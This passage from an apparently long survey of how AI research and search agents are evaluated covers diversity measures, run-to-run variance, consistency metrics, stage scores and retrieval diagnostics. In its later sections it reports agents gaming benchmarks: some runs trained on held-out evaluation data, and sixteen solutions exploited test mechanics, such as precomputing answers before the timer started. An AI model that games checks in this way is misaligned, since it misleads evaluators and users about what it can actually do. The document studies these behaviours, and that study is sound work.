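This can't be the whole explanation, because the models keep the same order when the benchmark scores formulas one at a time. The last column of the table shows the average score of the 20 formulas from each run that did best on the earlier data, without mixing them. The two GPT models may have produced better formulas as well as more varied ones. With only four models and one run per report, there is too little data to separate the two effects.

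Two runs on a report about price-chart patterns suggest one way variety could help, though they are too few to confirm it. GPT-6.1 Sol removed components of the report's method one at a time, found that some made no difference, and switched to an idea based on price movements within the day. It scored 82.1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly tuned the settings of the original method, and it scored zero because none of its 123 formulas was good enough to enter the pool.

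### Different things called diversity

These studies use the word "diversity" for quantities that need not agree.

| Study | What the measure compares | Part of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Embeddings of the code | All valid steps |
| Audran-Reiss and colleagues | Types of machine-learning model | Up to five first drafts |
| *Report2Alpha-Bench* | Daily returns of the formulas | Each of seven rounds |

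Replacing one type of image network with another may only require changing one name, which would barely move an embedding but count fully in the entropy measure. Removing one condition from a share-ranking formula is also a tiny edit, but it could change the daily returns a lot. Conversely, two long programs with little code in common could rank shares almost identically.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity in another way, using language models to judge how distinct a system's written ideas are from one another. With GPT-5.4, its system for generating research ideas scored 8.3 for distinctness, against 6.2 for a single prompt. The system also won the largest share of comparisons among the AI methods when the same software carried out every method's ideas on eight FML-bench tasks. But it also reads papers and develops each idea over several rounds, so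 its success can't be credited to diversity alone. When Yu and colleagues varied the system's components to see what made the ideas novel, none of the differences in novelty was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

A task's starting point may matter as much as the definition. An MLE-bench agent has to build a solution from raw data, so varied first drafts protect it against ending without a working one. An FML-bench agent starts with a program that already runs, so this protection is less valuable. That could explain why Audran-Reiss and colleagues found a benefit from varied first ideas while spread predicted so little in FML-bench.

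None of these studies applied another study's definition to its own runs. Researchers could make a rough first comparison using the 1,620 hand-labelled edits from FML-bench, by calculating the entropy of each agent's edit types and checking whether it ranks the agents in the same order as spread does.

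## Repeated runs: is the result reproducible?

Three runs per agent and task, as in FML-bench, give only a rough idea of whether a result is reproducible. The valid step ratio doesn't measure reproducibility, because it counts failures within a run, and an agent with few failed steps can still get a different result each time.

If a task is scored as right or wrong, a single run gives a success rate of either 0% or 100%, whatever the agent's true rate is. A graded score from a single run can mislead as badly. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another run.

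Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the most likely token every time, did not make the runs identical. Small rounding differences can still change a token, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. A changed token can alter the agent's next action and everything that follows.

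### Average, best of k and all k

Repeated runs allow three summaries of success. If an agent has a probability $p$ of solving a task, and its runs are independent, then

$$\text{average}=p,\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. A benchmark averages each quantity over its tasks. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on the other two:

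| Agent | Average | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The erratic agent is better for someone who can check its answers and try again. The steady agent is better for unattended work, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. With a 34.4% chance of solving each task in each run, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. So the model solved some tasks reliably and rarely or never solved others, but on a large group the result varied by chance from run to run.

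### Consistency of outcomes, actions and resources

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose measures of how alike repeated runs are. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and they used the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

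Outcome consistency depends on $\hat p_t$, the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$, averaged over $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{outcome}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The preprint's figures are lower and now obsolete because its formula wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results site, explains the correction.

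Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. With unlimited runs, the erratic agent in the table above would score 0.04, but with five it would average 0.23, because on some tasks all or nearly all of its runs would agree by chance. Agents that fail consistently also get high outcome consistency scores. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both scored 0.84.

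Two further measures compare the paths that runs took, and Princeton University's *Methodology* page restricts them to successful runs. For each pair of runs $i$ and $j$ on a task,

$$C_{\text{types}}=1-\overline{\text{JSD}(P_i,P_j)},\qquad C_{\text{order}}=1-\overline{\frac{d(a_i,a_j)}{\max(|a_i|,|a_j|)}}$$

where the bars mean averages over pairs and tasks. $P_i$ gives the proportions of each type of action in run $i$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, is 0 if two runs have the same proportions and 1 if they share no action type. The edit distance $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of actions into the other. For example, one run might search, search, read and answer, while another searches, reads, searches and answers. Their action types match perfectly, but it takes two edits to align the four actions, so their order consistency is 0.5.

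Resource consistency uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of a resource divided by its mean $\mu_r$. The resources include cost, time and the number of actions:

$$C_{\text{resource}}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

A score of 0.61 means that the typical variation is about half the average amount used.

The table combines the GAIA results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page with the τ-bench results in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

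| Consistency of | All 15 agents, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.58–0.84 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Action types | 0.71–0.90 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Action order | 0.53–0.79 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Resource use | 0.54–0.77 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

GPT-5.5 was the fifth most accurate agent on GAIA but the least consistent in both the types and the order of its actions. It was much more consistent on τ-bench, where airline requests allow few sensible sequences of actions. Web questions allow many more, so consistency scores depend on the task as well as the agent.

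Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar actions across runs but vary the order, a pattern they call "what but not when". This is partly a result of the formulas, since two runs with the same order necessarily have the same mix of actions, and by the definitions above the score for types can never be lower than the score for order. More surprisingly, they found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

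### Are varied paths a fault?

An agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection, noting that an agent that always gave the same ideas would be useless for brainstorming, and that optimising for consistency during training could suppress the exploration needed to find new strategies. They say users may leave path consistency out of the total, or use it to diagnose problems rather than as a target. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents might explore during development and then follow one fixed plan when deployed.

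That answer is reasonable for customer service, where an auditor may need to know what the agent will do. It suits search less well, because every new problem needs fresh exploration. Path consistency makes up a ninth of the overall reliability score by default, so a search agent that varies its approach loses points unless someone changes the weights.

The measures would also miss differences in the ideas that runs try, which matter most in solution search. Every Autoresearch run alternates between editing the program and running it, so two runs could score close to 1 for both action types and order while trying entirely different training methods. Comparing their ideas would require something like the embeddings or hand labels used in FML-bench.

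### What makes runs disagree

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) changed one condition at a time to find out why agents that operate desktop software can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. Their GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of tasks from the OSWorld benchmark at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

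The later experiments used three runs per task and compared the same tasks before and after each change. McNemar's test looks at the tasks that switched between "solved in all three runs" and "not solved in all three". If $b$ tasks became reliable and $c$ stopped being reliable, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With 30 gains and 10 losses, McNemar's statistic is 10, which would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.002). With 210 gains and 190 losses, the net improvement is still 20 tasks, but the statistic is only 1. A task that goes from one success to two doesn't count in this test, so the researchers also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task.

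Randomness in choosing tokens caused only part of the inconsistency between runs. Removing it raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 12.5% to 18.0% for the model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. The next table gives the same measure for three stronger models under other changes.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
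|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, no explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with explanations | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |

Vague instructions were an important cause. An agent can interpret a vague request differently each time, and only some interpretations pass the grader. But the researchers used the grading program to help write the clearer instructions, and the explanations after failed attempts also drew on it. An ordinary user's agent would have neither. Much of the improvement was also in accuracy as well as consistency. With clearer instructions, GPT-5's average success rate rose by 10.5 points, and its rate of success in all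 three runs rose by 12.2 points.

Results also varied between runs because agents chose different plans. Condensing feedback from earlier runs into a plan helped GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less reliable than it was with clearer instructions alone. A second round of refinement brought GPT-5 to 65.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 66.2%, which recovered most of Claude's loss. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude's preference for solving tasks with code caused changes that their feedback system missed.

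### When variation is useful

An erratic agent can be useful in open-ended search because results are graded and the user may run the agent several times and keep the best program. How much this helps depends on whether the user can recognise the best program without the test data.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how much an agent's results vary between identical runs. Their agents improved a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.715 on a million hidden flights. They tested three agents on two models each, with 52 runs for each pairing of agent and model. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 that separated the pairings' averages.

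Keeping the best of three runs, judged on 100,000 flights that the agents were allowed to use, raised the typical hidden score by 0.0081 over a single run. This is close to the most that selection could have achieved. In the model of lucky winners by Hu and Tang, described earlier, the real gain from keeping the best of $K$ runs is

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $e$ that of the scoring error, and $\kappa_3$ is about 0.85. With perfect scoring, the gain would be 0.85 × 0.0107, or 0.009. A set of 100,000 flights has a scoring error of only about 0.0015, which hardly changes this. If the error were as large as the differences in quality, the real gain would fall to 0.0064, and the winner's score would overstate its quality by the same amount.

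Keeping only the highest-scoring run also favours runs that cheat. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the flights meant for evaluation, and these included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore rejected such runs before choosing the best one. Even the programs that followed the rules kept only about a third of their gain when tested on flights from the following year, so the choice of best program depended partly on which year's data was used.

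An information-search agent has no such validation score for choosing among its answers. It can state its confidence, but on GAIA the chance that an agent was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one ranged from 57% to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Those figures compare answers to different questions, and choosing among several answers to the same question could be even harder. A high pass@k may therefore be of little use to someone who cannot check the answers.

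### How many runs are enough

To detect a true difference $\delta$ between two agents four times out of five, at the usual 0.05 significance level, each agent needs roughly

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. On a benchmark where $\sigma$ is 1.5 percentage points, this gives 9 full runs for a gap of 2 points and 36 for a gap of 1 point. A single task needs many more runs, because nothing averages out the luck. Separating the flight-delay agents would take about 39 to 113 runs each. With only three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. On one pass-or-fail question, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 350 runs per agent.

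A significance test that compares a single run from each of two systems can show that the runs differ, but not that the systems do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons.

Another way to choose the number of runs is to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the agents themselves. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the choice of model and other components explained 39.4% of the variation between runs when the analysis included runs that missed a minimum standard. A single run therefore has a reliability of 0.39, on a scale where 1 means no noise. By the standard formula, averaging three runs would raise this to 0.66, and averaging 14 would raise it to 0.9.

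Process measures also need repeated runs, since reach or the timing of the first improvement can vary between runs as much as the result does. The average scores of the two leading agents in FML-bench differ by 0.001, and each has a standard error of about 0.01. By the first formula, telling these agents apart would take nearly 5,000 runs of every task. If the gap is really that small, no practical number of repeats will show which agent is better.

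## Scoring the stages of a research run

A research agent can do badly because it starts from a poor idea, can't get a good idea to work, or finds a good program and later spoils it. The final score can be equally low in all three cases. Li and colleagues tried to tell these weaknesses apart with three stage scores, which software calculates from the record of a run using fixed rules.

### Seven models on 36 tasks

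Each of seven models attempted the same 36 tasks three times, making 756 runs, all with Claude Code as the harness. The tasks come from a benchmark that Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AutoLab*. Fifteen ask the agent to speed up ordinary software, ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running machine-learning models, and four involve programming graphics chips with Nvidia's CUDA system. The agent always starts from a working program with plenty of room for improvement and has between 2 and 12 hours.

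The starting program scores 0. On speed tasks, the score is

$$s=\frac12\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)}$$

where $m$ is the running time of the agent's program, $m_B$ that of the starting program and $m_R$ that of a reference solution written by a human. On one task the starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100, so a program that takes 18 scores 0.93. Matching the reference scores 0.5 on this scale, but most of the other tasks use a linear scale on which it usually earns the full 1.0. Averages over the 36 tasks can rank the models, but they don't show how close the models come to human work.

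| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 |

The study comes from the Meituan group that makes LongCat. The group's own model finished sixth, so there is no sign that the design favoured it.

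The gap between the strongest and weakest model roughly halves when only the best of three runs counts, partly because taking the best run helps an erratic model more than a steady one. The gap shrank much less, from 0.41 to 0.37, when Xu and colleagues ran eleven mostly earlier models on the same tasks.

### How the three scores work

The instructions tell the agent to save each change as a commit, a permanent snapshot of the code, before running its main experiment. Li and colleagues remove the commits that only did bookkeeping, and the benchmark's software scores the rest.

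Suppose a run has six commits that score 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The first 0 is the untouched starting program, and the second is a version that ran but gave wrong answers.

Solution framing measures how high and how early the best score rises. If $\bar h_i$ is the best score up to commit $i$, then

$$\text{framing}=\frac13\left(\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bar h_i+\frac15\sum_{i=6}^{10}\bar h_i+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=11}^{20}\bar h_i\right)$$

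A run with fewer than 20 commits carries its last best score forward, and commits after the twentieth don't count. In the example, the three averages are 0.44, 0.70 and 0.70, so framing is 0.61. The starting program usually takes the first position, so even an agent that reached a perfect score with its first change would get only 0.93.

Execution measures whether the changes work. Each commit after the starting program earns

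$$s_i=g_i\,d(n_i)$$

and the execution score is the average. Here $g_i$ is 1 if the program runs and passes any correctness check, and 0 otherwise. The discount $d$ depends on $n_i$, the number of failed builds (attempts to turn the code into a runnable program) on the way to that commit. It is 1 with no failures, then 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, and 0.50 for four or more. If the agent in the example had one failed build while repairing the wrong answers, its five changes earn 1, 0, 0.85, 1 and 1, for an execution score of 0.77.

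Feedback control combines two quantities. Retention is the final score divided by the peak, here 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. Recovery looks at each setback, meaning a drop of more than 0.01 from one commit to the next:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{share of the lost score regained}}{\text{number of commits it took}}\times D$$

The factor $D$, between 0.5 and 1, lowers the credit if the agent tested extra versions between commits. A run's feedback score is the average of its retention and its mean recovery, or just its retention if it had no setbacks.

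The agent in the example had two setbacks. It fixed the wrong answers in one commit, which earns a recovery score of 1 if it tested no extra versions. It never recovered from the final drop, which earns 0. Mean recovery is then 0.5 and feedback control is 0.68. Without the wrong answers, only the final drop would count and feedback control would be 0.43, so the agent gains 0.25 by breaking its program and promptly fixing it.

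### Two models with similar results

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same average score and the same framing score. They differ in the other two stages, and far more in the behavioural diagnostics, which are simpler figures that Li and colleagues report alongside the stage scores. A round is a scored commit by the agent.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
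| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Rounds per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Share of peak reached in the first round | 45% | 84% |
| Builds per round | 0.51 | 7.49 |
| Rounds with a build error | 0.8% | 17.6% |
| Setbacks per round | 0.134 | 0.069 |
| Retention | 0.959 | 0.988 |
| Recovery, when there was a setback | 0.614 | 0.323 |

The diagnostics don't support very well either of the changes that the stage scores suggest, which are making Gemini 3.1 Pro a more careful programmer and teaching GPT-5.5 to handle setbacks.

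Gemini 3.1 Pro had few setbacks because it made few attempts. When it did have one, it recovered much less well than GPT-5.5, and Li and colleagues themselves put its high feedback score down to retention and limited exposure to setbacks. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a share $q$ of a model's runs contains a setback, then

$$\text{feedback control}\approx\text{retention}-\frac q2\,(\text{retention}-\text{recovery})$$

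The reported figures imply that about 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a setback, compared with 59% of GPT-5.5's. If the two models swapped these percentages, GPT-5.5 would score about 0.92 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.79. The formula assumes retention is the same with and without setbacks. This isn't quite true, but the reversal is too large to depend on that assumption.

The two models also do very different amounts of work per commit. The share of rounds with build errors was 22 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for GPT-5.5, but Gemini also ran about 15 times as many builds per round. It had one round with an error for every 43 builds, compared with one for every 64 for GPT-5.5. So the models probably differ much less in carefulness than in error rate per round.

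### The effect of asking for commits

All three scores use the commit as their unit. An agent that privately tests ten versions and commits the best one appears to make rapid progress with no setbacks. If it had committed all ten, its curve would have risen later and might have dipped several times, although the final program would be the same. The discounts for failed builds and extra tests partly correct for this in the execution and feedback control scores, but the framing score has no such correction.

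Besides asking for commits, the experimenters told the agent to write down a hypothesis for every change, keep a journal, and go on working while it still had ideas and time. Commits make it easier to go back to a good program, and the journal may help the agent avoid repeating a mistake. Agents without these instructions might well score lower on feedback control.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower when Xu and colleagues ran them on the same tasks, at 0.50 and 0.38 instead of 0.652 and 0.502. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because Xu and colleagues used a different harness, Terminus 2, and perhaps different machines. A cleaner test would have the software take snapshots automatically and compare final scores with and without the request for commits. The instructions didn't make every model persistent, since Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after 66 minutes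 on average despite budgets of at least two hours.

### Framing and the result it should explain

The framing score can't exceed the best score of the run, and neither can the area under the best-so-far curve in FML-bench. So the fact that Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first in both framing and average score is little evidence that better framing caused its better results.

Because short runs carry their best score forward, an agent that stops early can also get the same framing score as one that keeps improving. An agent that reaches 0.60 with its first change and then stops has a framing score of 0.56. So does an agent whose best score rises through 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 in its first four changes, averages 0.63 over the next five and stays at 0.70 after that. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to be an example. After the first round, GPT-5.5 closed 47% of the remaining distance to a perfect score,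 while Gemini 3.1 Pro closed 17%.

Despite its name, the "solution framing" formula does not assess the agent's idea. A good idea with a bug in its first version starts with the same low score as a bad idea. In the six-commit example, the version with wrong answers counts as a failed execution and a setback, and it also delays the rise of the framing curve. Because the three scores overlap and summarize the same trajectory, it is risky to treat the lowest as the cause of a poor result.

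*Report2Alpha-Bench* relies on judgement to assess some of what these formulas miss. To assess document understanding, an annotator follows written rules to check how many of a broker report's core methods appear in the agent's plan. Annotation also helps to establish whether the agent's research goal drifted after the harness condensed its earlier history. These measures can reveal a misunderstanding before it affects any score. However, two annotators may disagree, whereas anyone who applies Li and colleagues' rules to the same record should get the same number.

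### CUDA and model development

Li and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck depends on both the kind of task and the model. Outcome scores for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a model's weakness can change from one category to another.

| Tasks | GPT-5.5, average | GPT-5.5, best of three | Gemini 3.1 Pro, average | Gemini 3.1 Pro, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.493 | 0.722 | 0.490 | 0.529 |
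| Model development | 0.623 | 0.738 | 0.645 | 0.819 |

On CUDA tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes found a strong program but couldn't do so consistently, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely found one. On model development, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the better best result and the larger gap between its average and best results. Repeated runs would therefore help GPT-5.5 most on CUDA, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would benefit more on model development. However, there are only four CUDA tasks, so each model's CUDA figures come from only 12 runs.

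In Xu and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent so long reasoning about CUDA tasks that in 9 of its 12 attempts it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out. It scored 0 on all four CUDA tasks but averaged 0.35 on model development. A run that ends this way may contain no setback to recover from, so feedback control has almost nothing to measure.

Xu and colleagues read the records of all 302 runs that scored zero and sorted them by cause: the agent ran out of time or context, submitted work that wasn't good enough, broke a rule, or hit a fault outside its control. One CUDA task that bans certain functions accounted for half of the rule violations.

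### Changing the harness

Li and colleagues also ran three of the models in their developers' own coding tools and in OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with any model. The table shows the change from the same model's score in Claude Code, which is already the developer's own tool for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the overall changes are calculated here from the results for the four task categories.

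| Model and harness | Change in average | Change in best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenCode | −0.003 | +0.035 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | +0.019 | −0.009 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | +0.014 | −0.011 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Kimi Code CLI | +0.055 | +0.010 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, OpenCode | +0.046 | −0.004 |

The three models ranked in the same order in every setting, and the harness mainly affects stability, Li and colleagues conclude. The results for Kimi K2.7 Code fit that conclusion, since its average rose while its best runs hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.7 shows the opposite pattern.

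Most of these changes may be due to chance. In Xu and colleagues' runs, a model's scores on the same task typically had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.19. With three runs on each of 36 tasks, the difference between two harnesses would have a standard error of about 0.02, so only Kimi K2.7 Code's higher averages stand out.

Overall averages can also hide larger effects that cancel each other out. Codex CLI raised GPT-5.5's average on software-speed tasks from 0.584 to 0.650, but lowered it on CUDA tasks from 0.493 to 0.394.

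Xu and colleagues found much larger harness effects when they tested four models in three harnesses on 25 of the tasks. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a lightweight harness called pi-mono and 0.64 in a modified version of mini-swe-agent, and the ranking of the models also changed between harnesses. The modified harness included instructions to keep optimising and not to submit the first working version. Li and colleagues put similar advice in the task instructions, so agents received it in every harness. They also used only mature coding tools as harnesses. These two choices may explain why the harness made so little difference in their results.

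### New ideas and shortcuts

A high score can come from an original method, a standard one or a trick. To find out which, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 sort 252 solutions, the best of the three for each model and task, into eight categories. They then checked by hand every solution it labelled as novel.

Only three solutions, or 1.2%, kept the label. GLM-5.2 designed a reversible circuit that compares numbers without needing spare wires. Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion and shifting the previous frame to match. LongCat-2.0 found a few bits in an image classifier that make the whole network fail when flipped. The largest group, with 111 solutions, combined several well-known techniques.

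The true number of novel solutions could be somewhat higher. Claude Opus 4.8 had instructions to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, and nobody reports checking the solutions it rejected. The review also excluded any original program that scored lower than a standard one from another run. Many of the tasks have a textbook solution, so an agent has little reason to invent anything.

Sixteen solutions exploited the way the benchmark tests programs, five times as many as were novel. One task is to quickly count the edits that separate two strings of letters, across a million pairs. In one run, Claude worked out how the test generated its pairs, calculated all the answers during the warm-up, and looked them up once the timer started. The solution scored 1.0. The stage formulas would not lower such a program's scores, because it runs, passes the correctness check and keeps its high result.

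GPT-5.5 produced eight of the sixteen shortcuts, so more than a fifth of its 36 best solutions were shortcuts. Its best-of-three average is only 0.022 above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If each of the eight scored 0.1 more than a legitimate solution would have, they would account for the entire lead, unless Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained from shortcuts.

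## Information-search agents: checking each query against known evidence

A solution-search agent gets a measured result after each trial, so it is clear which steps helped. An information-search agent gets no such measurement after a query. Researchers can instead use relevance labels, which list in advance the documents that support the answer to each question. A simple program can then check each query's results against the list, without needing another language model to judge whether the query was useful.

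BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark that contains the bird question described earlier, has human labels for all 830 questions. On average, each question has 6.1 evidence documents, which are relevant to the question. About 2.9 of these are also gold documents, which contain enough to derive the answer. For the bird question, a page about the heights of state capitols might be evidence, and a page naming Idaho's state bird might be gold.

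### Six agents with one search tool

Liu and Zhu ran all six agents in the same harness with the same search tool. Each search returns snippets of up to 512 tokens from five documents, and a second tool opens a full document. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the final answer matches the reference. No other judgement in the main analysis needs a language model.

| Agent | Correct answers | Gold documents found | Runs without an answer | Median searches |
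|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% | 33 |

The most accurate agent ran the fewest searches, while the least accurate ran the most. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer to 38.0% of the questions, mostly because it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Search snippets made up 85% of the text in the window, so opening fewer full documents would hardly have helped.

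### What each search adds

Liu and Zhu divide a run into episodes. An episode is one search plus any documents the agent opens before the next search. If $E$ is the set of evidence documents for a question and $C_k$ the set of those found by the end of episode $k$, then

$$\text{cumulative recall}_k=\frac{|C_k|}{|E|}$$

An episode is productive if it finds a new evidence document, redundant if it finds only evidence the agent already had, and unproductive if it finds none. The wasted tail is the number of episodes after the last productive one.

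For example, a question might have six evidence documents. An agent's first search finds two of them, its second finds none, its third finds one more, and its fourth returns one it has already seen. Six further searches find nothing. Cumulative recall is 0.5 from the third episode onwards. The run has two productive episodes, one redundant episode and seven unproductive ones. Its wasted tail is seven episodes long.

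Across the six agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with cumulative recall after 25 episodes, but only 0.16 with the amount of text in the agent's context at the end. Six agents are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but recall had the higher correlation in all 10,000 resamplings of the questions.

Between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes, depending on the agent, added no new evidence. Much of this is unavoidable under this definition. A run of 32 searches on a question with six evidence documents can have at most six productive episodes, so at least 81% of its episodes must add nothing. Some unproductive searches are also useful. Kimi K2.6 ruled out Texas and Washington by checking the clues against them before it reached Idaho, but a page that rules out Texas is unlikely to be on the list of evidence.

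The labels can also be incomplete. An agent that finds a copy of an evidence document under another identifier gets no credit. *CORE* (2026) uses 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions with fuller labels, which include near duplicates and documents that support a single step of the reasoning. Missing labels would make some good searches look unproductive, though they would affect all six agents.

### Missing the evidence or misusing it

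Liu and Zhu sort errors into retrieval gaps, where the agent never found a gold document, and utilization gaps, where it found at least one but still failed to give the correct answer.

Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the agents. In more than half of these cases, the agent had found no evidence documents, so it was probably searching in the wrong area. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, with utilization gaps making up 52% of its errors. Its accuracy was within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would gain more from better queries, and Kimi K2.6 from using its evidence better.

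This diagnosis depends partly on whether unfinished runs are counted. Excluding runs without an answer lowers the share of retrieval gaps among Tongyi DeepResearch's errors from 57% to 39%. In those runs, the agent had often found a gold document before it ran out of space.

Some of the errors behind a utilization gap may be failures to open the right page rather than bad reasoning. A document counts as found when it appears in the search results, even if the agent sees only a snippet that omits the crucial sentence. The agents typically opened only one to three documents per question.

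Other errors may come from the questions or the scoring. When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o all the evidence documents directly, it still answered only 87.5% of the questions correctly. It scored 87.4% with only the gold documents, so the extra material did not lower its accuracy.

They also estimate that up to a fifth of an agent's wrong answers differ from the reference mainly in format, and that tidying the text would fix roughly that share. This looks too optimistic, because their test counts two strings as a formatting mismatch when their similarity is between 0.6 and 0.85. "1996" and "1997" have a similarity of 0.75, so the test would treat a wrong year as a formatting mismatch.

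The balance between the two gaps may depend on the benchmark. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests agents on questions set in Korean contexts, reports many failures after the agent had found the required evidence. Some agents attached a correct intermediate result to the wrong part of the question, and others never combined what they had found in separate lines of search.

Liu and Zhu attribute the differences in recall to the agents' queries because all six agents used the same search tool. That is mostly fair, although a tool can suit one agent's style of query better than another's. Recall also depends on how many results the tool returns. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that even ordinary keyword search could supply most of the needed evidence on BrowseComp-Plus if it was well configured and returned enough documents.

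### Long searches as a symptom

Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. The agent found its last piece of new evidence only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later in failed runs, and most of the extra length came after that point.

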